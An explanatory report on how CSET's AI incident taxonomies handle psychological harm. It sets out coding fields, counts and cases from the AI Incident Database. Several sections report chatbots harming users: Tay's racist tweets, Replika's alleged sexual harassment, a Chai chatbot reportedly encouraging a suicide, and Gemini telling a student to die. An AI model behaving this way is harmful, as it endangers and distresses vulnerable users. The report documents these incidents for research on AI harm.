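# Psychological harm in CSET's taxonomy of AI incidents

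## Where psychological harm stands in the two editions of the taxonomy

Psychological harm was a category in the first edition of CSET's taxonomy of AI incidents, published in 2021, but is not one in the second edition, published in 2023 and still the latest. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a policy research center at Georgetown University. It wrote both editions to classify entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of events in which, according to news reports and other public sources, an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The change is easy to overlook because the second edition mentions psychological harm more than once and clearly treats it as real. But it has no separate field for psychological harm among those that annotators fill in after reading the reports on an incident.

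### The database and its taxonomies

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. According to its *About* page, a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Its editors want to make similar failures less likely to recur, and the database was modeled partly on the catalog of known software vulnerabilities that security researchers keep. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. That definition doesn't exclude distress, so the database can include a case in which a chatbot frightened someone, regardless of how any taxonomy treats distress. But the editors work mostly from press coverage, legal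 allegations and other public disclosures, so they usually have somebody's account of the event and seldom an examination of the person it hurt.

Each incident in the AI Incident Database is a collection of reports, so without a taxonomy, anyone who wanted to know how many incidents involved children would have to read all the reports. A taxonomy is a fixed set of questions that annotators answer for each incident, so that other people can filter and count the answers. The database hosts more than one taxonomy. Its founder argued in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), the post announcing CSET's first edition, that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the technical causes of an incident rather than the kind of harm. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, contributors are responsible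 for their own taxonomies, so the decision to leave out a category for psychological harm was CSET's.

### The two editions

McGregor announced the first edition in a post on July 8, 2021. The post credits Zachary Arnold, Helen Toner, Alex Friedland, Alexandru Muscă and McGregor, along with a changing group of Georgetown students who did the coding. The taxonomy was also the basis for *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief that CSET published the same month on the damage that malfunctioning machine learning systems might do.

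Annotators applied the first edition to 100 incidents. In a field called "harm type", they recorded what kind of harm an incident had caused or nearly caused. The options formed a single list, which included psychological harm, harm to physical health or safety, financial harm, harm to civil liberties, and harm to social or political systems. Annotators could choose psychological harm without first deciding whether the harm was of a kind that an outsider could observe.

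The second edition came two years later, in July 2023, in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). The report presents the CSET AI Harm Framework, a general scheme that any organization can adapt to its own data, and CSET's own adaptation of the framework to the AIID. Only this adaptation, formally named the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID, is the second edition of the taxonomy. Mina Narayanan, Ankushi Mitra and Yu-Jie Liao wrote its annotation guide with Hoffmann and Frase. The framework grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 incidents and out of talks with bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

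CSET says it developed and applied the new taxonomy from June 2022 to June 2024, starting about a year before the report appeared. By its own count, it had annotated nearly 300 incidents when it ended the work.

The AI Incident Database labels the first edition CSETv0 and the second CSETv1. Its *CSETv0* page lists the fields of the first edition, including psychological harm, but opens with the introduction written for the second. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the current taxonomy has a category for psychological harm. The fields and the totals on the page, which come to about 100 incidents, are from 2021.

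No third edition seems to exist. In 2026 the database listed three applied taxonomies: CSETv1; Goals, Methods, and Failures; and a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository. CSET used the database again in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which sorts incidents by how the harm came about, for example through deliberate misuse or a human supervisor's failure to step in. The report builds on the 2023 framework and keeps its categories of harm.

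### The four elements of AI harm

Under the framework, an incident counts as AI harm only if all four of these are present:

1. an entity that experienced the harm
2. a harm event or a harm issue
3. a direct link between that harm and the behavior of the AI
4. an AI system

The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing. For the AIID, Hoffmann and Frase set two thresholds. Tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, requires a specific victim who could in principle be identified. Intangible harm requires only that annotators can characterize the people affected, for example by a shared trait or by their presence at the time. Hoffmann and Frase chose the looser test because hateful content and discrimination tend to affect groups.

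A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. Running the same light at an empty crossing is a harm issue, because the fault could injure someone another day. The distinction is fairly easy to make for physical injury but much harder for distress, and this difficulty affects the choice of categories.

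The direct link requires that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, but the AI need not be the sole cause. Hoffmann and Frase count a 2018 crash in Arizona as AI harm because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian whom its software was slow to recognize. They exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance and the train's AI played no part.

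The system also doesn't have to malfunction. Pornographic deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, count as AI harm even though the software does what its user wants. Hoffmann and Frase describe the outcome as reputational and psychological harm. By CSET's reasoning, psychological harm can therefore meet all four parts of the test.

The framework leaves the definition of AI to whoever adapts it. For the AIID, CSET counts machine learning and other contemporary techniques as AI and excludes rule-based programs and traditional automation. A chatbot that ran entirely on handwritten rules would fall outside the definition, even if it caused someone severe distress.

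### Why psychological harm counts as intangible

Hoffmann and Frase divide all harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, and a third party can watch it happen, verify it afterward and judge with certainty whether it occurred. Intangible harm generally does not meet these criteria, although its causes and consequences may be visible. They classify psychological harm as intangible, along with pain and suffering, damage to a reputation and loss of trust.

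Their example is a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. A bystander could see the video and the child crying, but not the harm itself, which might be there even if the child never cried or nobody else was in the room. A week later there would be little evidence left to check, whereas a broken arm would still show up on an X-ray.

CSET treats psychological harm as real but hard to verify. In a shorter explainer of the framework, it lists mental and psychological harm among its examples of harm that has definitely occurred but that others may not be able to observe directly. CSET separates tangible from intangible harm for a practical reason. People from different backgrounds tend to agree on whether a tangible harm took place, much more than they do about intangible harm, so organizations can pool their records of tangible harm.

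CSET's annotators reviewed one incident in which it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed. A Scottish soccer club had installed an AI camera to follow the ball during broadcasts. In a match in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed much of the play. Some would call this an inconvenience, but Hoffmann and Frase note that others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which would make it harm. The facts were not in dispute, so more reporting would not obviously have settled the question.

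Looking back on the coding, Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, reported in 2024 that better definitions and examples had reduced disagreement between annotators but had not removed it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal histories. They also singled out intangible harm as a source of uncertainty, since it is inherently hard to tell whether such harm definitely occurred or only might have.

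The contrast with the broken arm is strongest for a passing upset that leaves no trace. Distress that sends someone to a doctor does leave records, and the framework allows for this indirectly. Each harm is either tangible or intangible, never both, but one can lead to the other. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of psychological harm that requires medical treatment, which then costs the patient money. The financial loss is tangible even though the distress that led to it is intangible. An annotator could therefore record the financial loss without having a category for the distress.

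### Named as a harm, but not recorded as one

Psychological harm appears at three levels in the 2023 report and is less prominent at each successive level. It is one of the first examples in the definition of intangible harm. In the general framework it is optional. Hoffmann and Frase suggest several categories of intangible harm that their annotators had encountered, then add that organizations could also use psychological and reputational harm. The taxonomy for the AIID has no category for psychological harm. There CSET records three "special interest" intangible harms: detrimental content (such as misinformation and hate speech), differential treatment based on a protected characteristic (such as race or sex), and violations of rights or democratic norms.

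| Intangible harm | General framework | Second edition, for the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Detrimental content | Suggested category | Recorded |
| Bias and differential treatment | Suggested category | Recorded, if based on a protected characteristic |
| Violations of human or civil rights | Suggested category | Recorded, in one category with democratic norms |
| Harm to democratic norms | Suggested category | Recorded, in one category with rights |
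| Infringement of privacy | Suggested category | No category of its own |
| Psychological harm | Mentioned as a possible addition | No category of its own |
| Reputational harm | Mentioned as a possible addition | No category of its own |

Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that many other intangible harms are relevant to AI, such as privacy violations and psychological harm. They say they chose their categories of harm because those harms occur relatively often in the AIID, the AI and policy community had significant interest in them at the time, and annotators can assess them with sufficient certainty.

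Of the three, frequency is the weakest reason for leaving psychological harm out. In the first edition's coding of the same database, psychological harm was the second most common type of harm. That count came from a small set of incidents and included harm that nearly happened, but it hardly suggests that annotators rarely encountered psychological harm.

Policy interest is a better reason, but Hoffmann and Frase were describing the concerns of 2023, and interests have since changed. When MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adopted ten harm categories based on CSET's, it added psychological harm as a new one.

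CSET probably chose which categories to keep mainly by how easy they were to assess. An annotator with a news story about a racist chatbot can usually read what the chatbot wrote and decide whether it was hate speech. To record psychological harm, the same annotator would have to know how the chatbot's words affected a particular person, and the story may not include that. CSET had a similar problem even with the three categories it kept. After reviewing many incidents, Hoffmann and Frase stopped separating harm events from harm issues for intangible harm, because the line was too unclear and the reports often lacked the necessary detail. Adding psychological harm as a fourth category would therefore not have been enough to separate the people an AI system had distressed from those it might have distressed.

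The report said that future editions might specify and record additional categories of intangible harm. It also described plans to extend the framework to the severity and spread of harm, and said that research into ways of measuring both was under way, particularly for intangible harm. Annotation ended eleven months after the report came out, and CSET has published no further edition.

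## How to code an incident that caused distress

In the first edition of the taxonomy, annotators could record distress by choosing psychological harm from the list of harm types. Annotators using the second edition answer more than twenty questions about whether harm occurred and what caused it, none of which is about distress.

### The first edition: harm type and severity

Annotators could choose several harm types for one incident, including harms it had only nearly caused. In a separate field, they classed the whole incident as having caused harm, as a near miss, or as unclear. Suppose a self-driving car stops inches from a pedestrian, who is badly shaken. The physical harm nearly happened and the psychological harm did happen, but the annotator can give only one answer for both, so later readers can't tell from the coding which of the two was the near miss.

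Annotators also estimated the overall severity of the harm. The AI Incident Database publishes definitions for five levels, and those from "minor" upward cover both harm that occurred and harm that nearly did.

| Severity | Harm to people's bodies | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None mentioned | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | None mentioned | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
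| Moderate | People injured but not killed | Material effects on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed | Significant disruption of those interests or liberties, at least regionally or nationally |
| Critical | Many people killed | Serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests, nationally or globally |

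Mental suffering doesn't appear at any level. An annotator could interpret "injured" to include psychological injury, or count someone's peace of mind as a social interest, but nothing in the definitions suggests either reading, and two annotators might well interpret them differently. A person who sleeps badly for months after a chatbot threatens them has plainly suffered more than a minor inconvenience, but to choose a higher level, the annotator needs an injury, or damage to property, money, society, politics or liberties.

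The first edition could show that an incident involved psychological harm, but not how severe that harm was. If an incident has both "psychological harm" and a high severity rating, the rating probably comes from another harm in the same incident, such as a death.

### The second edition: two rounds of questions

CSET documented the second edition in an annotation guide dated July 25, 2023. The definitions of the individual fields are also on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Annotators assess tangible harm first and intangible harm second, in roughly this order:

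1. Answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the AI could affect physical objects, whether it was for entertainment, and whether the incident was only a test. Then judge whether harm could be expected in that setting.
2. Decide whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or could occur later.
3. Decide whether an AI system was involved, and whether the harm can be linked directly to its behavior.
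4. Decide whether there is a specific victim whom someone could in principle identify.
5. Use those answers to assess the level of tangible AI harm.
6. Answer questions about access to public services, violations of rights or democratic norms, minors, detrimental content, and differential treatment.
7. Decide whether there was a special interest intangible harm, or a risk of one.
8. Answer the questions about AI involvement and the direct link again, this time for the intangible harm, and decide whether a characterizable group of people experienced it.
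9. Assess whether all this amounts to an AI special interest intangible harm.

CSET added the questions about the setting to focus annotators on essential details, and Paeth and colleagues report that the questions reduced disagreement. But they suit distress poorly. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, incidents with physical objects are more likely to involve damage or injury, and those with entertainment systems are less likely to. CSET also reasons that people expect less truthfulness from entertainment, which makes detrimental content less likely there. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, has no physical parts, since CSET doesn't treat software as embedded in hardware just because people open it on a phone. An annotator might reasonably class it as entertainment too. Both answers lower the expectation of harm, though the risk with such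 a product is mainly emotional. These answers don't decide the outcome, because annotators still assess the harm itself afterward.

If people were hurt, the annotator also records the number injured, which must be zero unless the harm is to physical health or safety. A person who has nightmares for a year is therefore not counted. The threshold for physical harm is very low, so a scraped elbow counts as an injury just as a lost limb does.

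For the summary question about intangible harm, annotators decide only whether the incident involved one of the three special interest harms, which are detrimental content, discrimination and violation of rights. CSET warns in its definition that the question is "not assessing if an intangible harm occurred". A psychiatrist's report of severe distress would not justify a "yes" if the incident involved none of the three.

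A "yes" also doesn't establish that an AI system was involved or that any group experienced the harm, because annotators consider both only afterward. Because the question covers "harm or risk of harm", a "yes" can mean that abuse hurt thousands of people or only that it might have hurt someone.

The taxonomy has a separate question about minors because the question about differential treatment would miss them. US federal law protects people over 40 from age discrimination, but minors are not a protected class. Hoffmann and Frase say that the answer about minors does not affect the assessment of harm. If a chatbot terrifies a ten-year-old, the annotator can record that the incident affected a child but has no field for recording the child's fear.

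### Tay: coding what the chatbot wrote

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. CSET coded the incident under both editions of its taxonomy. The database's public pages show only some of an incident's fields, so a field missing from a page may not be blank. Readers can check it in the database's downloadable snapshots. Tay's public page omits the harm type and severity that annotators chose under the first edition. The first-edition answers it does show are about the system and its users, for example that Tay was software only and took its input from Twitter users.

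The second-edition coding is more informative. On the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page, the answer for special interest intangible harm is "yes", with a note that mentions racism, misogyny, far-right views and attacks on some religions in Tay's tweets. The note is entirely about what Tay wrote, and the annotator didn't need to find anyone the tweets had upset.

The later question about a harmed group would not have required evidence of distress either. CSET's examples of characterizable groups include "Twitter users", who qualify by taking part in an activity. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologized for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", so it's fair to suppose some people were hurt. But the coding is a judgment about content, so I would be wary of anyone who cited it as a record of psychological harm.

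### Replika: two complaints about one companion app

CSET coded two incidents involving Replika, a companion app whose makers market it as "the AI companion who cares". Comparing them shows that the coding depends heavily on whether the distress came with offensive content.

In incident 456, users accused the app of sexually harassing them. The AI Incident Database lists "yes" for special interest intangible harm and "no" for whether the AI was embedded in a physical system. It doesn't show which of the three special interest harms the annotator had in mind, but detrimental content seems most likely. CSET's list for that category includes insults, threats and sexual abuse material. It doesn't include unwanted sexual messages from a chatbot, but it is open-ended. The year, 2021, is an estimate, understandably, since many users complained about many conversations. In such cases, CSET's rule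 is to enter the date of the earliest occurrence.

In Incident 474, paying subscribers reported in February 2023 that their Replika companions had suddenly changed. The chatbots forgot shared memories and rejected sexual advances, which affected users' mental health and their connections with the chatbots, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 474* page. The entry rests on a single report, from Vice, which described users as being in crisis. CSET coded the incident using the second edition of its taxonomy, but the public page shows only the incident number from that coding.

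Under CSET's published definitions, most of the answers would probably be "no". A chatbot that declines to flirt has not insulted or threatened anyone. There was no reported discrimination and no obvious violation of rights. A subscriber who paid for a companion that no longer behaved as before might claim a financial loss, but coding that loss would record the subscription fee and not the grief. Under the first edition of the taxonomy, an annotator could have chosen psychological harm.

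Of the two incidents, 474 has the more explicit description of distress, but it is harder to record because the second edition has no suitable category for what users felt. Their distress does have a direct link to the AI, since they were reacting to the chatbot's own behavior.

### A death after weeks of conversation

In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for about six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had been very anxious about the climate, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged him to end his life for the good of the planet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* page lists two other taxonomies for the case but neither of CSET's, so the answers below apply the second edition's rules unofficially.

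| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did tangible harm occur? | Yes | The man died |
| Was an AI system involved? | Yes | Eliza was a language model |
| Is there a direct link? | Yes or maybe | His widow blamed the conversations, but he was already anxious |
| Is there an identifiable victim? | Yes | His identity is discoverable, although the press withheld his name |
| How many people died? | One | The harm was to physical health |
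| How many were injured? | None | Deaths do not count as injuries |
| Was there detrimental content? | Yes | CSET's list includes the promotion of self-harm |
| Was a minor involved? | No | He was an adult with a young family |
| Did a characterizable group experience the intangible harm? | Probably | Users of the app would qualify |

The direct link is the hardest of these to judge. His widow told the newspaper La Libre that without the conversations her husband would still be alive, which is the kind of claim needed to show a direct link. Another newspaper, De Standaard, tried the same chatbot technology and found that it could encourage suicide. That makes her account more credible, but it can't establish what would have happened to this man without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues point out that such questions may be impossible to answer.

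Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behavior, whereas the field definition requires only that it "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. An annotator can easily defend "yes" under the looser field definition, but a cautious one might choose "maybe" under the stricter requirement.

The coding captures the death and the chatbot's encouragement of it, but has no field for the weeks of fear and despair that came before. The database lists his family and friends among those harmed, but an annotator using the second edition could not record their grief either. The first edition would have worked somewhat better, since an annotator could have chosen both physical and psychological harm. They would have rated the severity "severe", but only because of the death.

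If someone had intervened and he had survived unhurt, an annotator could still record the detrimental content, and might also record a tangible near miss, which CSET defines as harm prevented only by luck, randomness or an atypical intervention. His despair would then count as a sign that he might have died, not as a harm in itself.

### Where coding can go wrong

An incident can involve detrimental content without causing distress, and the most tempting mistake is to treat the first as proof of the second. CSET notes in its definition that such content is often not harmful in itself, though it can lead to injury, damage or loss. The category also includes scam emails and misinformation, which may cost people money or mislead them without causing much anguish. A researcher who used detrimental content as a proxy for psychological harm would count Tay because of its tweets, along with many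 incidents in which nobody reported being upset.

The same researcher would miss distress that came without offensive content, such as that of Replika users who lost their companions. Gradual harm is even easier to miss, because annotators can only code incidents that enter the database. Hoffmann lists the adverse effects of AI companions on human relationships among the harms that rarely appear as individual incidents.

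Two CSET annotators classified every incident independently under the second edition. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. This process should catch slips, such as a wrong date or an overlooked mention of a child. It helps less with distress, because both annotators read the same reports. If those reports don't describe how the victim felt, the annotators can agree without having any evidence about it.

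CSET's annotators may answer "yes" to differential treatment only if there is clear evidence of discrimination, and must mark conflicting accounts as unsure. The definition of detrimental content has no comparable rule. Paeth and colleagues do not quantify how often annotators disagreed, so it's hard to say how much the guidance helped.

A soccer camera in Scotland mistook a referee's bald head for the ball. Under the first edition, an annotator who believed that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress could code the incident as psychological harm, while one who saw only an inconvenience would not. Under the second edition, both would probably answer "no" to all three special interest harms, since the camera produced no abuse, discriminated against nobody and violated no one's rights. Their codings would match even though they still disagreed about the distress, so some of the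 second edition's consistency may come from leaving out a question that annotators disagree on.

Annotators could record in free-text notes that a victim described panic or grief, but nobody can count such notes without reading them. For technical questions, annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy save the relevant passage from a report, explain their reasoning, and mark each answer as known or only potential. Recording the same three things about distress would let later readers separate a victim's own account from an annotator's guess.

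## What CSET's coded incidents show

Annotators using the first edition chose "psychological harm" for 18 of the 100 incidents they coded. This is the only direct count of psychological harm in CSET's data, because the second edition has no field for counting it directly.

### The first edition: 18 incidents out of 100

The AI Incident Database shows the five most common harm types from the first edition. The last column gives the closest match for each in the second edition.

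| Harm type in the first edition | Incidents | Closest category in the second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Social or political systems | 19 | Violations of rights or democratic norms, in part |
| Psychological harm | 18 | None |
| Physical health or safety | 17 | Tangible harm |
| Civil liberties | 16 | Violations of rights or democratic norms |
| Financial harm | 12 | Tangible harm |

An incident can have several labels, so these counts can overlap. They also include harm that nearly happened. Annotators classed 41 of the 100 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The published totals don't show how many of the 18 incidents labeled with psychological harm are among the 41, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 18.

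The severity ratings don't help much either. Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear. Since the level definitions don't mention mental suffering, annotators may have rated some of the 18 negligible because no other level fit.

In *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, McGregor (2021), the database's founder, used an early version of these data to argue that existing safeguards such as lab tests and independent certification were ready for only the 24% of incidents that involved physical health and safety. According to the essay, harm to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half. The general point holds up, since harm other than physical injury was clearly common, but "more than half" doesn't follow from the current totals. The three labels appear 53 times, and because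 they can overlap, they might cover as few as 19 incidents. The copy of the essay on the AI Incident Database notes that CSET's classifications have since changed, which may also be why the share for physical harm no longer matches.

### Which incidents got the label

The AI Incident Database's public incident pages generally leave out the first edition's harm type, so a full list of the 18 incidents has to come from the database's downloadable snapshots. A test copy of the *Incident 1* page lists psychological harm as the only harm type, which identifies that incident as one of the 18.

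In this incident, the filters on YouTube Kids, a video app for children, let through videos with sex, drugs, violence and conspiracy theories. Many of the videos closely resembled cartoons such as Peppa Pig. YouTube's algorithm then recommended some of them to children. The problem lasted from at least 2015 to 2018.

CSET's description of the incident covers the videos and the failed filters, but it lists the number of children as unknown and doesn't describe how any of them reacted. The annotators seem to have inferred psychological harm from what the children could see. This is reasonable, but it relies on content, much as a "yes" for detrimental content does in the second edition, so the first edition didn't necessarily have better evidence of psychological harm even though it named it.

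Two other incidents could plausibly be among the 18. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 55*, a child asked an Amazon Echo Dot for a song and the device started to play pornographic results. The other incident involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay. CSET coded both under the first edition, but without the harm type, neither is certain to be included.

### Was psychological harm too rare for a category?

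Hoffmann and Frase gave frequency as one of three reasons for their choice of intangible harms. The first edition's figures don't support leaving out psychological harm on that ground. Annotators recorded it in 18 incidents and harm to civil liberties in 16, yet the second edition kept harm to civil liberties.

The gap of two is too small to show that psychological harm was more common. Even if the 100 incidents had been a random sample, a count of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 27%. A couple of different decisions by annotators would have reversed the order. But frequency could justify CSET's different treatment only if psychological harm were noticeably rarer, and it wasn't.

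CSET could fairly reply that its annotators had spent a year applying the new taxonomy by July 2023, so Hoffmann and Frase could draw on more incidents than the first edition covered. The mix of incidents may have changed, and categories such as detrimental content may have become much more common. Outsiders can't check this without a count of psychological harm in that larger set. Hoffmann and Frase also said only that the harms they kept were relatively frequent, which doesn't imply that the others were rare.

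Frequency was also not meant to be the only criterion. The coding of the YouTube Kids incident illustrates how hard psychological harm is to assess.

### The second edition: no count to recover

CSET's charts for the second edition, on the AI Incident Database, cover things like the sector, the system's autonomy and the basis of any discrimination. Race is the most common basis, with 43 incidents, followed by sex with 21. No chart covers detrimental content or incidents involving minors.

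A researcher could count those two fields from the snapshots, but neither would be a good substitute. A count of detrimental content would include Norman, an image-captioning system that MIT researchers deliberately trained on captions of gruesome deaths, even though both CSET annotators found no harm. One noted on the AI Incident Database that detrimental content was involved but that "no entity experienced harm because of it". The other reasoned that the system had only produced violent captions in a controlled experiment. The count would also miss distress that came without offensive content, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for psychological harm.

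The field for minors identifies incidents that disproportionately affected or targeted children, whatever the harm. It could therefore include a school admissions algorithm that treated applicants unfairly, even without evidence of distress, but would exclude an incident that distressed only adults.

A researcher could still use the two fields together to find incidents worth reading about. A search for detrimental content involving minors should turn up the YouTube Kids and Echo Dot incidents, and the researcher could then check the reports for accounts of how the children felt.

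A better test would be to check how CSET coded those of the first edition's 18 incidents that it recoded for the second. The AI Incident Database shows a "yes" for special interest intangible harm for YouTube Kids, so CSET still recorded that incident under another heading. If most of the 18 were coded this way, CSET stopped naming the harm but still recorded the incidents, which is a less serious loss than if many were coded "no".

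The sector chart is weaker evidence. It gives one count for all coded incidents and another for those that met CSET's definition of AI harm.

| Sector | All coded incidents | Met CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
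| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Incidents in entertainment and education met the definition less often than those in the other three sectors. Some of the difference could come from incidents that caused only distress, since annotators had no category for it. But incidents that were tests, didn't involve AI or caused only trivial annoyance would also fail the definition, and the chart doesn't separate these from the incidents that caused only distress.

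### How much of the database CSET coded

Three totals have been published for the second edition. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 classified incidents, a figure already in their September 2024 preprint, which appeared after annotation had ended. Hoffmann wrote in 2025 of more than 200, and CSET's documentation gives nearly 300.

The first two figures are consistent. The third might include incidents that annotators worked on but never published. It might instead combine both editions, which would give at most 314 incidents, and fewer once duplicates are removed. That explanation fits the arithmetic but not CSET's documentation, which dates all the work to June 2022 through June 2024. 214 is the safest figure for anyone using the public data because it counts classifications in the database.

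The share of the database that CSET covered has fallen as the database has grown:

- In 2024, with more than 750 incidents in the database, 214 was at most 29%.
- In October 2025, with more than 1,200, it was less than 18%.
- By December 2026, it was probably around 13%. This assumes that the database kept growing by about 30 incidents a month, roughly its pace in 2025, and so passed 1,600.

Even CSET's higher figure would now be under a fifth. The missing incidents are also disproportionately recent. The first edition's 100 incidents date from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the count of 18 comes from a time when few people had long personal conversations with chatbots.

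### Why 18% is not a rate of harm

The database has no record of people who used AI without trouble, so the 18% figure isn't the share of users whom AI psychologically harms. Nor is it the share of AI failures that cause psychological harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes psychological harm among the harms that count and excludes routine inconvenience. But editors record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, so the 18 incidents shouldn't be counted as 18 confirmed injuries.

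Incidents also vary widely in size. One child hearing pornography from an Echo Dot is one incident, and so are several years of disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot has millions of users, so even a rare fault can affect thousands of them. Whether such a fault becomes one entry or many depends partly on how journalists report it.

Journalists affect which incidents enter the database. Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents events that grab attention or relate to current debates. Its sources are mostly English-language news, and apart from "global", the first edition's five most common locations are all in the United States, the United Kingdom or New Zealand. Submissions are voluntary, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident view*, the reports vary in quality and depth.

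These biases can lead to both overcounting and undercounting of psychological harm. Cases like a chatbot threatening its user may be overrepresented because they make good stories, while someone who slowly becomes more anxious and tells nobody will never appear in the database. Undercounting seems more likely overall because most distress is private, but the database can't confirm this.

The 18% figure is also not a reliable estimate for the database itself. Hoffmann acknowledges that CSET did not choose the incidents for its 2023 framework at random and that they were not representative of the database at the time. CSET probably did not choose incidents for the first edition at random either. The first-edition incidents discussed here are numbers 1, 6, 41 and 55, which suggests that annotators mostly worked through early entries.

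### The Mechanisms of AI Harm

Hoffmann's 2025 report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, is CSET's main attempt since then to learn from the coded incidents. From the more than 200 cases, Hoffmann identified six ways in which harm comes about. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where developers build a system to do harm
- misuse, where a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions
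- attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, including errors and biased output
- failures of human oversight, where the people supervising a system don't catch or correct its mistakes
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where someone has deployed it

Because the original incidents weren't a random sample, Hoffmann then tested the six mechanisms on 200 randomly sampled incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, and most incidents were unintentional. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the developer had built the system to cause harm or a user had misused it. In the first edition, annotators classed only 4 of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the higher share fits Hoffmann's observation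 that incidents involving pornographic deepfakes have surged.

Hoffmann concludes that no single kind of safeguard will prevent AI harm, that the risk so far depends only weakly on how capable a model is, and that governments should make incident reporting mandatory. These conclusions are about causes, and the report has no category for mental harm. The published results for the random sample of 200 incidents don't break them down by type of harm. Such a breakdown would have given a much better estimate of how common psychological harm is in the database than the first edition can.

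Several of Hoffmann's examples clearly involve mental harm. They include generative AI systems that threatened users and dozens of incidents with apps that make sexual deepfakes. Hoffmann treats these deepfakes as a form of violence against women and girls. In another example, doctors grew anxious about losing their licenses if they ignored an algorithm's scores for the risk of opioid misuse. Their anxiety partly explains why they prescribed less, which left some patients in more pain. Hoffmann describes the harm to the patients, not to the doctors.

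Recording both the type of harm and its mechanism would help prevention. Better filters might have spared children some of the videos on YouTube Kids, but they would not have helped Replika's subscribers, who were upset by a change in the product.

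## Who has counted psychological harm since CSET stopped

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is the closest thing to a successor to CSET's coding. It uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, and psychological harm became one of them in 2026. Other researchers have counted psychological harm to children, or chatbot conversations about suicide, but only part of their evidence comes from that database.

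CSET's annotators stopped in June 2024, so they never coded the best-known cases of people who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots. The AI Incident Database has grown quickly since then, and lists new incidents numbered 1471 to 1618 for May through July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

### Three cases after June 2024

A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after talking for several months to a persona on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. The case became public in October 2024. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product had no way of routing him to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm. Nobody disputes the conversations or the death, but the causal link between them is an allegation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports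 that lawsuits over such deaths allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, and a settlement normally leaves such claims undecided.

Incident 1375 in the AI Incident Database, which involves ChatGPT, is even harder to code. It concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI has said that the person later identified as the suspect had used ChatGPT. The entry's title adds the allegation that the company did not alert the Canadian police after violent chats had been flagged. Neither statement shows how the chats affected the user's state of mind. The shooting surely caused survivors and bereaved families to suffer, but the link between their suffering and the AI depends on whether a warning would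 have prevented the shooting.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as an example. Like Tay's tweets, the message would count as detrimental content under CSET's second edition.

### How the MIT tracker works

Simon Mylius built the tool while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that it sends two requests per incident to Claude, Anthropic's language model:

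1. The first asks the model to summarize the reports, list the harms they describe, and assign the incident to a risk domain and a type of cause.
2. The second asks it to rate how severe each harm was, using only the structured information from the first.

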